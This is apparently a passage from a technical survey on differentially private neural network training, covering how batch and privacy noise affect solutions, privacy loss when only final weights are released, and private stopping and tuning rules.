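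This is good evidence that batch noise still helps when Gaussian noise is added. But the gradients were not clipped, and they grew during training. Clipping would have limited their length to 1, so the Gaussian noise was weaker relative to the gradient than in DP-SGD. We also can't tell from test accuracy alone whether batch noise narrowed the generalisation gap or helped the network learn more in 72,000 steps.

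The experiment varies the batch size while holding the Gaussian noise fixed, so it doesn't test whether Gaussian noise is itself helpful. Testing that would require fixing the batch size and varying the amount of Gaussian noise, with the best step size and stopping time for each amount.

### Linear least squares

Sander and colleagues then analysed simple models in which they could work out where training ends up. They used a stochastic differential equation (SDE) to model training as a continuous process with a random component.

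In linear regression with more examples than weights, the final weights scatter around the least-squares solution. Along a direction where the inputs have variance s, the variance of this scatter is

ηk²/2 + τ²/(2s),

where η is the step size, k measures the batch noise and τ measures the added Gaussian noise. (The paper has τ²/4 in place of τ²/2, but the equation it solves gives τ²/2.) As in the earlier results on linear regression, the noise adds variance without moving the average, so neither kind favours a better solution.

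With more weights than examples, SGD and gradient descent started from zero both find the exact fit with the smallest norm. Constant Gaussian noise would keep the weights from settling, so Sander and colleagues made the noise shrink as the loss fell. They proved that the expected squared distance between the weights with and without this noise is at most ητ² times the number of weights times the loss accumulated over the run. The two solutions can therefore be close, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the noisy one to be better.

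### A diagonal network with two inputs

Batch noise can change the solution in a diagonal linear network, one of the simplest models where this happens. With two inputs, its output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, as in linear regression, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares:

β₁ = p₁² − q₁² and β₂ = p₂² − q₂².

Training adjusts the p's and q's, which all start at a small positive number α. Suppose the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and label 2. Every pair of coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits it exactly. Ordinary linear regression, starting from zero, would reach (0.8, 0.4). The sparse solution, (1, 0), uses only the first input.

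The gradient changes each p and q in proportion to its current size, so the p's grow exponentially and the q's shrink exponentially. With very small steps, the coefficients at any time are

β₁ = α²(e^(2z) − e^(−2z)) and β₂ = α²(e^z − e^(−z)),

where z rises from zero until the network fits the example. The first exponent is twice the second because the first input is twice as large. If α is small, z has to become large before the network fits the example, and by then β₁ is far ahead of β₂:

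| Starting weights α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Large starting weights give nearly the same answer as linear regression, and small ones give a nearly sparse answer. Sparse answers generalise better only if the true relationship involves few of the inputs.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that batch noise acts like smaller starting weights. The batch noise in each p and q is proportional to the weight itself, and proportional changes that average to zero still shrink a typical weight: a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of it. In their SDE model of SGD, the effective starting weight for input i is

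α · exp(−2η · (mean square of input i) · (total loss over the run)).

A slower fall in the loss therefore means a sparser solution. In their simulation with 100 inputs, only five of which mattered, SGD came closer to the true coefficients than gradient descent did. When they restarted gradient descent from the smaller weights given by the formula, it reached about the same solution as SGD. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extended this kind of result to deeper diagonal networks and realistic step sizes.

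Pesme and colleagues state that SGD always generalises better than gradient descent in this model, but their formula allows exceptions. A single example produces no batch noise, so suppose the training set also contains (4, 2) with label 4, which the same coefficients fit. The first input's mean square is four times the second's, so if batch noise lowers the second effective starting weight from 0.1 to 0.09, it lowers the first to 0.066. The final β₂ then rises from 0.097 to 0.119, which makes the solution less sparse. This didn't happen in their simulation because every input had the same variance.

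### Adding Gaussian noise to the diagonal network

Sander and colleagues added Gaussian noise to this model and found that the noise lowers the effective starting weights further, by a factor of exp(−2ητ² · total loss), which is the same for every input. They found that it also pushes the coefficients in random directions that the training data can't correct.

Both effects appear in the example with inputs (2, 1), where all the noise is now added noise. Suppose the noise lowers the effective α from 0.1 to 0.09. This alone would reduce β₂ from 0.097 to 0.087. But noise of that strength also pushes β₂ randomly, and a push of one standard deviation takes it to about 0.03 in one direction or 0.24 in the other. If we treat the total loss as fixed, the solution is sparser than without noise only slightly more than half the time. β₂ averages about 0.14, compared with 0.097 without noise, so on average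 the noise does more harm than good in this small example.

The result was better in their simulation, which used the same 100 inputs as Pesme and colleagues' simulation. With τ = 0.5, noisy SGD ended closer to the sparse solution than SGD did, starting from either α = 0.1 or α = 0.01, possibly because the added noise slows the fall in the loss, which strengthens the effect of the batch noise. Batch noise lowers the effective starting weights without any random push, and with these settings its exponent is four times that of the added noise.

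Unlike privacy noise, the noise added in this model is proportional to each weight and fades as the loss falls. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that such fading noise gives no useful privacy guarantee, and that constant noise would stop the network from converging. They call their model a first approximation.

Constant noise would probably have the opposite effect on the starting weights. Without noise, p grows by the same factor as q shrinks, so their product stays at α². Noise proportional to the weights typically lowers this product. But if privacy noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to weights that start at 0.1, most of them will end up much larger than 0.1, and the network will behave roughly as if α had been large. Larger starting weights probably explain why privacy noise helped in the task that Shi and colleagues constructed, but they make a diagonal network's solution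 less sparse.

### Does isotropic noise help on its own?

Pesme and colleagues warn that their result depends on the shape of batch noise and would not hold for isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs are also evidence against a general benefit from isotropic noise.

*Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* (2022) compared independent noise at each step with noise that cancels the previous step's draw. The cancelling noise led to flatter minima and better generalisation. But full cancellation weakens privacy, because the running total of the gradients contains only the latest noise draw, while one person's contribution to it can grow at every step. By the accounting rule for Gaussian noise, 100 full-batch steps would need noise about 58 times as large as with independent draws for the same privacy.

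Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, used SDEs to analyse private training itself. They compared DP-SGD with DP-SignSGD, a simplified version of the optimiser Adam that uses only the sign of each coordinate of the noisy gradient.

| | DP-SGD | DP-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of training at fixed settings | Doesn't depend on ε | Proportional to ε when ε is small |
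| Loss that remains because of privacy noise, at fixed settings | Proportional to 1/ε² | Proportional to 1/ε when ε is small |
| Best step size | Proportional to ε when ε is small | Hardly depends on ε |

Halving ε without changing the settings therefore quadruples the loss that privacy noise adds to DP-SGD. If the trainer tunes the step size for each ε, DP-SGD and DP-SignSGD do about equally well. DP-SignSGD is easier to use because the same step size works at different privacy levels. Experiments on two text datasets showed the same pattern, including in test loss.

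This analysis treats privacy noise only as a source of error. It couldn't have shown a benefit from batch noise either, because it models batch noise as isotropic too. The main experiments also used logistic regression, which doesn't have separate sharp and flat minima. The results are therefore strong evidence about how privacy noise slows or limits training in simple models, but weak evidence about which solutions it favours in deep networks.

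### Privacy favours large batches

When no gradient is long enough for clipping to matter, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues' bound on the loss that remains after DP-SGD training is proportional to

v/B + C²T · ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²),

where v is the variance of a single example's gradient. The first term comes from batch noise and the second from privacy noise. Batch size doesn't appear in the second term, because a larger batch requires a larger noise multiplier but also divides the noise among more examples. A larger batch therefore reduces the first term at no cost in privacy.

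Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) proved in *Subsampling is not Magic* that the contribution of privacy noise stops depending on batch size as the number of steps goes to infinity, while batch noise keeps falling with larger batches. They found that large batches help even more in shorter runs.

The privacy budget also limits how far the batch and the noise multiplier can shrink together. *TAN Without a Burn* gives an approximation for random batches that holds only when σ is above about 2: ρ ≈ q²T/(2σ²), where q is the share of the data in each batch. In that range, halving both the batch and σ leaves ε roughly unchanged. Below it, ε rises steeply because the noise no longer hides an example that is in the batch. In the ImageNet run at ε = 8, the batch could shrink only from 16,384 to about 13,000 before σ fell below 2.

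The paper finds no meaningful privacy with σ below 0.5. Even at σ = 0.5, a batch of 128 would have about 26 times as much privacy noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient as the run with 16,384 images. The advantage of small batches in the fixed-ratio experiments is therefore mostly unavailable to anyone who needs a strong privacy guarantee.

The two views of batch noise can both be right. Batch noise makes each gradient less accurate, which affects how close training gets to a minimum, and it may also influence which minimum training approaches. These two effects conflict little on CIFAR-10, where accuracy hardly changed with batch size at a fixed σ/B. On ImageNet, private training must give up some of the benefit of batch noise to keep privacy noise down.

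Sander and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that improve non-private large-batch training, such as LARS, which adjusts the step size separately for each layer, but they didn't test this with DP-SGD. More data might also help, because Vyas and colleagues found no advantage for small batches when training makes only one pass over the data. The private ImageNet run made 922 passes over its images.

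## Does longer training always cost more privacy?

The usual accounting adds up the privacy loss from every step of a long run like the ImageNet one, as if an attacker saw the model after each step. But people often publish only the final weights, and noise from later steps may have hidden what the early steps revealed. For some simple loss functions, the total privacy loss then levels off as training continues. The results for neural networks are much weaker, and in some cases hiding the intermediate models gives no extra protection.

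### How later steps cover earlier ones

The earlier example with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Each step multiplies w by 0.95 and adds privacy noise. Suppose we train twice with the same noise, on datasets that differ in one patient's scan. Assume this difference shifts w by a small amount s at every step.

1. After one step, the two runs are s apart.
2. The next step shrinks this gap to 0.95s and adds another s, which makes 1.95s.
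3. A shift from k steps ago has shrunk by a factor of 0.95ᵏ, so the gap can never exceed s/0.05, or 20s.
4. Old noise shrinks as well, and the variance of the total noise levels off at about 10.3 times that of one step.

An attacker who sees only the final w has to detect a gap of at most 20s through that noise. The privacy loss ρ is the squared gap divided by twice the noise variance, so it is at most 20²/10.26 ≈ 39 times the ρ of a single step.

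| Steps | Gap between the runs | Cost if every step is visible | Cost if only the final w is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1s | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 12.8s | 20 | 18.4 |
| 50 | 18.5s | 50 | 33.4 |
| 100 | 19.9s | 100 | 38.5 |
| 1,000 | 20s | 1,000 | 39 |

Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved a general version for full-batch training. The loss has to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount λ in every direction. It also has to be smooth, meaning that its curvature never exceeds some amount β, and the step size η has to be below 1/β. If the noise in each step adds a variance of 2ηv to each weight, the cost after T steps is at most

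ρ = S²/(λvn²) · (1 − e^(−ληT/2)),

where S is the most that swapping one example can change the summed gradient. One of their examples has n = 5,000, S = 4, λ = 1, η = 0.02 and v = 0.0004. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives:

| Steps | ε by the usual accounting | ε for the final weights only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.27 |

Up to about 160 steps, the usual accounting gives the lower figure. Both figures are valid upper limits on the privacy loss, so the trainer can use whichever is lower. Chourasia and colleagues also found a loss function for which the true privacy loss is within a factor of four of their bound at every step, so there is little room to improve the bound.

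### Losses with flat directions

In a flat direction, nothing pulls the two runs back together, so the gap between them keeps growing. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) proved that the privacy loss still levels off if the trainer keeps the weights inside a bounded region, moving them back to the nearest point inside whenever they leave. The proof requires the training loss to be smooth and convex, which allows flat stretches but not separate valleys.

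Their argument looks only at the last R steps. Whatever happened before, the two runs can't be further apart than the region's diameter D. From then on, there are two things to pay for. The gradients still differ at every step, which costs more as R grows. The noise also has to hide the gap of up to D, which costs less as R grows, because more steps add more noise. Convexity ensures that the gradient steps themselves never widen this gap. For full batches, the proof gives a total of

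ρ = 4RL²/(n²σ_b²) + D²/(η²σ_b²R),

where L is the greatest possible length of a gradient and σ_b is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. With 1,000 examples, η = 0.1, and L, D and σ_b all equal to 1:

| R | Cost of differing gradients | Cost of hiding the gap | Total ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
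| 20,000 | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.085 |

The best choice of R gives a ceiling of 0.04, or an ε of about 1.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, for a run of any length. But the usual accounting reaches 0.04 only after 20,000 full passes over the data, so the ceiling would rarely matter in practice. In general, the privacy loss levels off after about nD/(Lη) steps. Altschuler and Talwar also proved a matching lower bound, so a better proof could improve this result only by a constant factor. The number of steps needed doesn't depend on the batch size, so small batches reach it in far fewer passes because each pass contains more steps. If the step size shrinks during training, the privacy loss keeps rising after that point, but more slowly.

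Longer training can even improve the privacy guarantee if the noise is added differently. The method in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) adds noise to the loss once, then runs gradient descent without adding more. For certain strongly convex losses, its privacy bound tightens with more steps, over the range the theorem covers, and approaches the bound for the exact minimum.

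### Why neural networks are harder

A neural network's loss isn't convex; it has many valleys. If two runs land on opposite sides of a ridge, the gradients push them apart, and a tiny early difference can grow instead of shrinking. Altschuler and Talwar thought that removing the convexity assumption would need new techniques, if it was possible at all.

The privacy loss of DP-SGD can level off even without convexity if the weights stay in a bounded region. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, proved this without assuming smoothness either. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, assumed a weaker condition than smoothness and found that the privacy loss levels off later, and at a higher value, than in the convex case.

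That higher value is a serious problem. In Chien and Li's theorem for full batches and smooth losses, each step can stretch the gap by a factor of up to c = 1 + ηβ. Once the bound has levelled off, ρ is at least (c² − 1)·D²/2 divided by the variance of the noise added to each weight at each step. With c = 1.01, reaching a ρ of 0.125, or an ε of about 2.5, would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.28D to every weight at every step, which would scatter the weights across the whole region. So although the theorem shows that the bound can level off, the guarantee would be very weak for a network trained with little enough noise to be accurate.

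### Cases where hiding the steps doesn't help

In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) constructed a loss that stores evidence from every step in the final weight. If the weight is 340.7, for example, the 340 is a running total of the evidence that a particular record was in the data, and the 0.7 is the latest noisy value. The next gradient step adds the evidence from the 0.7 to the total and clears the old value. The noise is too small to change the larger digits. When Annamalai attacked the final weight over thousands of training runs, the measured privacy loss matched the usual accounting at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10.

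So hiding the steps does not improve privacy for every possible loss. The bounded-region results still hold, because Annamalai's example stores a total in a weight that must be able to grow without limit. But nobody would train with this loss, and Annamalai leaves open whether hiding the steps also fails to help with ordinary losses, such as the usual classification loss on a ReLU network.

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, came closer to ordinary training. They audited image classifiers on CIFAR-10 by attacking them to find a lower bound on the privacy loss. They inserted the gradient that a worst-case record might produce, rather than the record itself, and put its full clipping length C in a single weight. After T steps, this had shifted the weight in proportion to TC, while the noise had a standard deviation proportional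 to σC√T. The resulting privacy loss is T/(2σ²), exactly what the usual accounting gives. The real training images hardly interfered, because a large network spreads their gradients over a huge number of weights.

Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy to a record that training uses at every step. This can't hold for strongly convex losses, where the pull towards the minimum shrinks the shifts a record caused in earlier steps. But for neural networks, it implies that DP-GD gains no privacy from hiding the intermediate models, because it uses every record at every step.

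The audits were less successful when the crafted gradient appeared only in every 5th or 25th step. Cebere and colleagues then designed a loss to preserve the effect of a single crafted gradient by pushing the weight further up if it was high and further down if it was low. Another 24 steps did not hide this effect when batches were large relative to the noise, but hid part of it when they were small. Even then, the privacy loss settled at a positive value instead of falling towards zero. Small-batch DP-SGD may therefore be somewhat more private than its accounting suggests, though nobody yet knows by how much for a real network.

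Most real records won't produce such extreme gradients. However, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier audits that planted a fixed image, looked only at the final model, and measured leakage close to the bound given by the accounting. Annamalai notes that these close matches came from models trained without random batches. Modi and colleagues also tested a version of DP-SGD that filters out suspicious examples during training and keeps the same formal guarantee, and existing audits found almost no leakage from it. They acknowledge that either this version is more private than the theory can show, or the audits are too weak to detect the leakage.

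### A convex substitute for a small network

Romijnders and Koskela (2024), in *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy*, avoided the problem by changing the model. Each hidden unit of a ReLU network is on for some inputs and off for others, and training changes which. They fix these patterns in advance with random directions uᵢ. The model is then

g(x) = the sum of vᵢ·x over all i for which uᵢ·x ≥ 0,

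and training adjusts only the vectors vᵢ. The output is linear in these vectors, so the loss is convex, and a small ridge penalty λ makes it strongly convex. The idea comes from a theorem that a wide enough two-layer ReLU network has an equivalent convex problem. That problem includes every possible on/off pattern, which is far too many to compute with, so Romijnders and Koskela use a random sample.

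They trained for 400 passes over the data in fixed batches of 1,000 images. On MNIST at ε = 4.76, the convex model reached 94.4% accuracy when the privacy accounting covered only the final weights. DP-SGD with the usual accounting reached 94.3% on a two-layer ReLU network and 94.9% on the convex model without the penalty. The best private linear regression they tried reached 77.4%. On CIFAR-10, the convex model was again about as accurate as the ReLU network.

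The new accounting gives a much lower ε for fixed batches. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15 clipping lengths and ηλ is 0.0001, a value that affected accuracy only weakly, the formula gives an ε of about 1.2 after 400 passes and never more than about 1.3. If every step were visible, the same run would have an ε of about 14. But DP-SGD with random batches already achieves 1.33 at that length, so the main advantage is that the trainer can use fixed batches, which are simpler and faster to run. There also isn't much room to increase ηλ, since doubling it to 0.0002 reduced accuracy considerably.

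### How width, depth and starting weights affect the cost

Clipping makes the usual privacy guarantee independent of the network's shape. *Initialization Matters*, a 2023 analysis, leaves out clipping to study how shape affects privacy. It models noisy full-batch training in continuous time and bounds the average privacy loss of the final weights. This bound is weaker than an (ε, δ) guarantee because the average can be low even if rare, severe leaks are possible.

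For a fully connected ReLU network, one part of the bound on privacy leakage grows in proportion to training time and another grows exponentially, so over a long run the bound worsens at an increasing rate rather than levelling off. It is only an upper limit, and it adds up the leakage over the whole run without using the fact that the intermediate steps are hidden.

The paper obtains clearer results for a linearised network, whose output changes linearly with its weights. The bound depends on a constant that measures the squared length of the gradients. The table gives this constant for a network with 1,000 inputs, 10 outputs and a width of 1,000, under LeCun and He initialisation, two common ways of drawing the starting weights. He initialisation gives the weights twice the variance that LeCun does.

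| Layers | LeCun | He |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 100 |

Extra width makes the bound worse in both cases. At five layers, doubling the width raises the constants to 5.6 and 90. Extra depth helps under LeCun initialisation because the gradients shrink from layer to layer, but smaller gradients also mean slower learning. For a fixed privacy budget, the two initialisations get the same bound on the training loss. LeCun initialisation thus seems to slow both leakage and learning, so it gives little reason to expect a better model at the same level of privacy.

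### When early stopping still protects privacy

If the privacy loss levels off, the noise no longer has to grow with the planned length of the run, and the U-shaped error curve from the single-weight example almost disappears. The table uses the same privacy budget as that example and the same assumption that one person's data shifts w equally at every step.

| Planned steps | Error if every step is visible | Error if only the final w is visible |
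|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1303 | 0.1302 |
| 70 | 0.0079 | 0.0045 |
| 200 | 0.0205 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000 | 0.1026 | 0.0040 |

A trainer with a strongly convex loss can therefore continue past the levelling-off point without further weakening the privacy guarantee, and can decide when to stop based only on accuracy and computing time. Overfitting may still be a reason to stop early. This holds only if the trainer keeps the intermediate models secret from everyone the guarantee is meant to protect against. When phones or hospitals send noisy gradients to a server, for example, the server sees every step, so the usual accounting applies.

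For an ordinary neural network, planning a shorter run still gives a stronger guarantee or allows less noise per step. Only the usual accounting gives a useful guarantee for such a network, and the audits give little reason to think that it greatly overstates the risk in full-batch training. Even with a convex model, the extra steps that don't raise ε may improve accuracy little. Romijnders and Koskela found that accuracy stopped improving at about the time ε stopped rising.

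## Choosing when to stop without leaking private data

The validation examples used to decide when to stop training may also be private. If they are, the decision can reveal information about them, and the privacy accounting for the gradient steps doesn't cover this leak. A private stopping rule must therefore either avoid private validation data or add noise to any result it computes from them.

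### Why keeping the best checkpoint breaks the guarantee

The usual rule is to keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best validation score. This choice makes the released model depend on the validation data.

Suppose checkpoints A and B each classify 8,000 validation scans correctly, and the trainer releases A if they tie. If the validation set gains one more patient, whose scan only B classifies correctly, the trainer releases B instead. An attacker who knows the rest of the data can then conclude that this patient was in the validation set. The probability of releasing B has risen from 0 to 1, which violates (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every finite ε unless δ is 1.

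The typical leak is much smaller, since a choice among 20 checkpoints reveals at most 4.3 bits about the whole validation set. But if the choice is based on exact scores, all of that information could concern a single person.

If nobody is in both the training and validation sets, the training examples keep their privacy guarantee, because the validation scores are computed from weights that are already private and from other people's data. A trainer could therefore use exact scores and still state an ε for the training examples, while acknowledging that the validation examples are unprotected. That ε has to cover the longest run the trainer might have chosen, even if the best checkpoint came early.

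### A stopping test with the wrong noise

Adding noise to the stopping test doesn't make it private if the amount of noise is wrong. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with 713 questions about whether an algorithm satisfies a stated privacy guarantee. One question describes a version of DP-GD that decides when to stop by adding noise to the total loss over all training examples and comparing the result with a threshold. The correct answer is that the algorithm isn't private, because the noise doesn't match how much one example can change the total loss.

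According to GPT-5's answer, which the paper prints, the mistake is that the test scales its noise to the clipping length C, which limits an example's gradient but not its loss. With logistic loss, for instance, the slope with respect to the network's output never exceeds 1, but the loss grows without limit as the prediction gets worse.

Suppose training continues while the total loss, plus noise with a standard deviation of 20, is above 1,000. One badly misclassified scan has a loss of 100, and the other patients' losses add up to 950. Training then continues 99.4% of the time if the scan is included and 0.6% of the time if it is not, so this single test has an ε of at least about 5.

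A valid version of the test would either cap each example's loss and scale the noise to the cap, or count errors, since each person changes an error count by at most 1. It would also need a share of the privacy budget and fresh noise, whereas the flawed algorithm seems to reuse the gradient noise. By GPT-5's calculation, the gradient steps in the question use only half of the budget, measured in ρ, so there was room for a valid test.

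### Stopping rules that use no private validation data

The simplest valid rule is to fix the number of steps before training. The trainer can choose this number using theory, published settings, or experiments on public or generated data. Fixing it adds no privacy loss and, unlike an adaptive rule, lets the trainer set the noise for the number of steps actually run.

A trainer can compute exact scores on public validation data as often as they like, but these data may be too different from the private data to show when to stop. For example, public photographs of common birds won't show when a model has learned to recognise the rare species in a private collection.

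### Noisy validation scores

When the validation data are private, the trainer can release noisy scores. Suppose 10,000 people, none of them in the training set, provide one validation example each. Swapping one person changes the accuracy by at most 0.0001. The trainer releases the accuracy 20 times, each time with fresh Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 0.005, or half a percentage point. The cost to the validation people is

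ρ = 20 · 0.0001²/(2 · 0.005²) = 0.004,

which the usual formula converts to ε ≈ 0.43 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

These scores are accurate enough to help choose between checkpoints. If one checkpoint is one percentage point more accurate on the validation set than another, the noise reverses their order only about 8% of the time. At an accuracy of 80%, the sampling error from validating on only 10,000 people is about 0.4 points, nearly as large as the noise. But the highest of the 20 noisy scores tends to overstate the chosen model's accuracy, by about 0.9 points on average if all 20 checkpoints are equally good.

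The cost rises quickly in smaller validation sets:

| Validation people | ρ for 20 scores | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 10.2 |

This makes it hard to monitor small groups. If 100 of the 10,000 patients have a rare disease, releasing the model's accuracy on them 20 times at ε ≈ 0.43 would require noise with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Xu and Chen's bounds suggest that small groups often need longer training than the average example, but a private validation score could hardly show this.

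The privacy loss from the scores doesn't add to the privacy loss from training because each person is in only one of the training and validation sets. A training example affects only the noisy gradients, and a validation example affects only the noisy scores and the decisions based on them. If the training run has ρ = 0.125, or ε ≈ 2.52, everyone's guarantee is at least that strong. For a patient with scans in both sets, the two privacy losses would add up to ρ = 0.129, or ε ≈ 2.57.

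This rule, called parallel composition, requires that no two parts of the data overlap. One of the questions from Wang and colleagues requires only that consecutive parts not overlap, so the same person could be in parts 1 and 3. Of the models they compared on this question, only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the problem, in one of five attempts.

Holding out data for validation also reduces accuracy. In Brown and colleagues' linear regression, moving 10,000 of 60,000 examples out of the training set would increase the squared error from privacy noise by 44%, because that error falls as 1/n², where n is the number of training examples. Using noisy scores on the training examples instead would keep all 60,000 for training, and with that many people it would hardly change ε. These scores couldn't detect overfitting, but they could show when privacy noise had started to raise training and test error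 together.

If the trainer only wants to know when accuracy first reaches a target, a method called AboveThreshold causes much less privacy loss. It adds noise once to the target and separately to each score, and reveals only whether the noisy score has reached the noisy target. In the textbook version, the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of failed tests. At ε = 0.43 with 10,000 people, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of only about 0.13 percentage points, and δ is zero. It stops at the first success, so it can't find the best of 20 checkpoints.

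### Changing the plan within a fixed budget

A trainer who fixes the noise and a maximum of 400 steps can stop earlier without special privacy accounting, because the privacy guarantee for 400 steps also holds for every shorter run. The accounting gets harder if the trainer also changes the noise or batch size in response to earlier results.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that the composition theorems available at the time let each step depend on earlier results, but required the number of steps and the privacy parameters of each one to be fixed in advance. They introduced privacy filters for parameters that are chosen adaptively. A filter checks the next step's parameters before it happens and halts the run if that step would exceed the privacy budget.

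Their filter required a somewhat larger ε than fixing each step's privacy parameters in advance would. Feldman and Zrnic removed this disadvantage in 2021 for Rényi differential privacy, a family of measures closely related to ρ. In *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022), Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues extended the result to algorithms that can fail badly with a small probability. Under their rule, the trainer adds up the ρ of each step and stops before the total exceeds the budget. The whole run then satisfies that budget, as if the trainer had fixed every step's ρ in advance.

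For example, with a budget of ρ = 0.125, a trainer might use half the budget on 200 full-batch steps with a noise multiplier of 40. If the trainer then infers from noisy validation scores that privacy noise is limiting the model's performance, they can lower the multiplier to 20 and take 50 more steps. A filter thus lets the trainer use the leftover budget to reduce noise in later steps, which halting early does not. But the filter can't remove noise from the steps already taken.

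Exact accounting can fail as a replacement for the ρ formula, which slightly overestimates ε. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, and Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, proved this independently. Exact accounting describes each step by a full curve of guarantees, and the curves of two possible continuations can cross, so that each protects better against a different kind of attacker. If the trainer chooses between them after seeing the first result, the combined run can be less private than either fixed plan.

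Tran and colleagues give a counterexample using DP-SGD, with each training record included in a batch with probability one half. After a step with a noise multiplier of about 0.77, the trainer takes either two steps at 0.5, or one at 10 and one at 0.1. Both plans stay within the privacy budget if fixed in advance, but choosing between them based on the first step's result can exceed it. Most of these multipliers are too small for useful privacy, so the counterexample shows that the rule is invalid but not how much this matters in an ordinary run.

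Regehr and colleagues proved a limit on the extra privacy loss for steps that are equally revealing in both directions (telling "scan present" from "scan absent" and the reverse). The true privacy parameters are at most the intended ones multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, plus a small addition to ε. The researchers don't know whether the real loss can be that large.

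In full-batch DP-GD, the trade-off curves for Gaussian noise never cross, so exact accounting remains valid when the trainer adapts the noise. For random batches, Rényi accounting is still the safe choice. Tran and colleagues propose a simpler filter that treats the total privacy loss as Gaussian, but it underestimates the loss at realistic batch sizes.

### Reporting the privacy cost afterwards

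Some practitioners prefer to train until the model is accurate enough and then report how much privacy the run has used. Without a maximum length, such a run has no differential privacy guarantee in advance, because it might continue indefinitely. Rogers and colleagues proposed the privacy odometer for this case, a running upper bound on the privacy loss that, with high probability, holds at every step.

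Inserting the final number of steps into the usual formula isn't generally valid. At any one step, the privacy loss exceeds the formula's ε with probability at most δ. But a stopping rule can make training more likely to end when the results happen to be unusually revealing, and a long run gives this many chances to happen. Rogers and colleagues proved that an odometer must sometimes report a larger ε than the formula gives for a run of fixed length. With 10,000 examples and δ = 10⁻⁵, their expression implies an increase of about 9%, ignoring constants. Adding up the ε of every step remains valid but gives much larger totals.

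If the noise is fixed and the run can stop at only 20 points, dividing δ by 20 in the formula is an easy correction. The chance that the privacy loss exceeds its reported limit at one or more of these points is then at most δ. At ρ = 0.125, this raises ε from 2.5 to 2.8.

Ligett and colleagues designed rules of this kind in 2017 for ridge and logistic regression. Their method starts with a very noisy model and gradually removes noise until the model is accurate enough, and the earlier, noisier versions add nothing to the final privacy loss. DP-GD can't remove noise this way, because the noise in each step has already affected where the next gradients are computed. Even a correct privacy loss reported afterwards may be higher than the people in the data would have accepted, so it makes sense to set a maximum as well.

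### Choosing between runs of different lengths

None of these rules finds the best planned length, because that requires comparing separate runs, as in the single-weight example. The planned length therefore has to be tuned, like the step size, and tuning on private data adds to the total privacy loss.

If each of 20 runs has ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, publishing all 20 gives a combined ε of about 4.8. Publishing only the best run doesn't automatically lower this. Suppose a run has a 2.7% chance of producing an unusually good model if a patient's scan is in the data and a 1% chance if it isn't, which is about the largest difference that ε = 1 allows. Over 300 runs, the chance that no run produces such a model is 0.03% with the scan and 4.9% without it. If the best model were mediocre, that would therefore be strong evidence that the scan was absent, corresponding to an ε above 5.

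Making the number of runs random weakens this evidence, because a mediocre best run could also mean that few runs took place. Liu and Talwar showed in 2019 that if the number of runs follows a geometric distribution and δ is zero, releasing only the best run has an ε at most three times that of a single run, however many runs the trainer expects to make. Papernot and Steinke (2022) extended this approach to the Rényi accounting that DP-SGD uses, where the privacy loss grows slowly with the expected number of runs. In both cases, the score used to compare the runs must also be private.

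Experiments often leave out the privacy loss from tuning. In Bombari and Mondelli's simulations, for instance, the budget of ε = 4 covers a single run and not the search for the best clipping length and number of steps. This is harmless with generated data, but anyone who repeated the search on patient records would have to count its privacy loss too.

### Two private stopping rules in practice

*Pre-trained Perceptual Features Improve Differentially Private Image Generation* (Harder, Jalali Asadabadi and colleagues, 2022) describes a stopping rule that adds almost no privacy loss. A network trained on public images computes features of the private images, and the method averages these features and adds noise to the average once. It then trains an image generator to match the noisy average. Further training causes no further privacy loss because it doesn't use the private images again.

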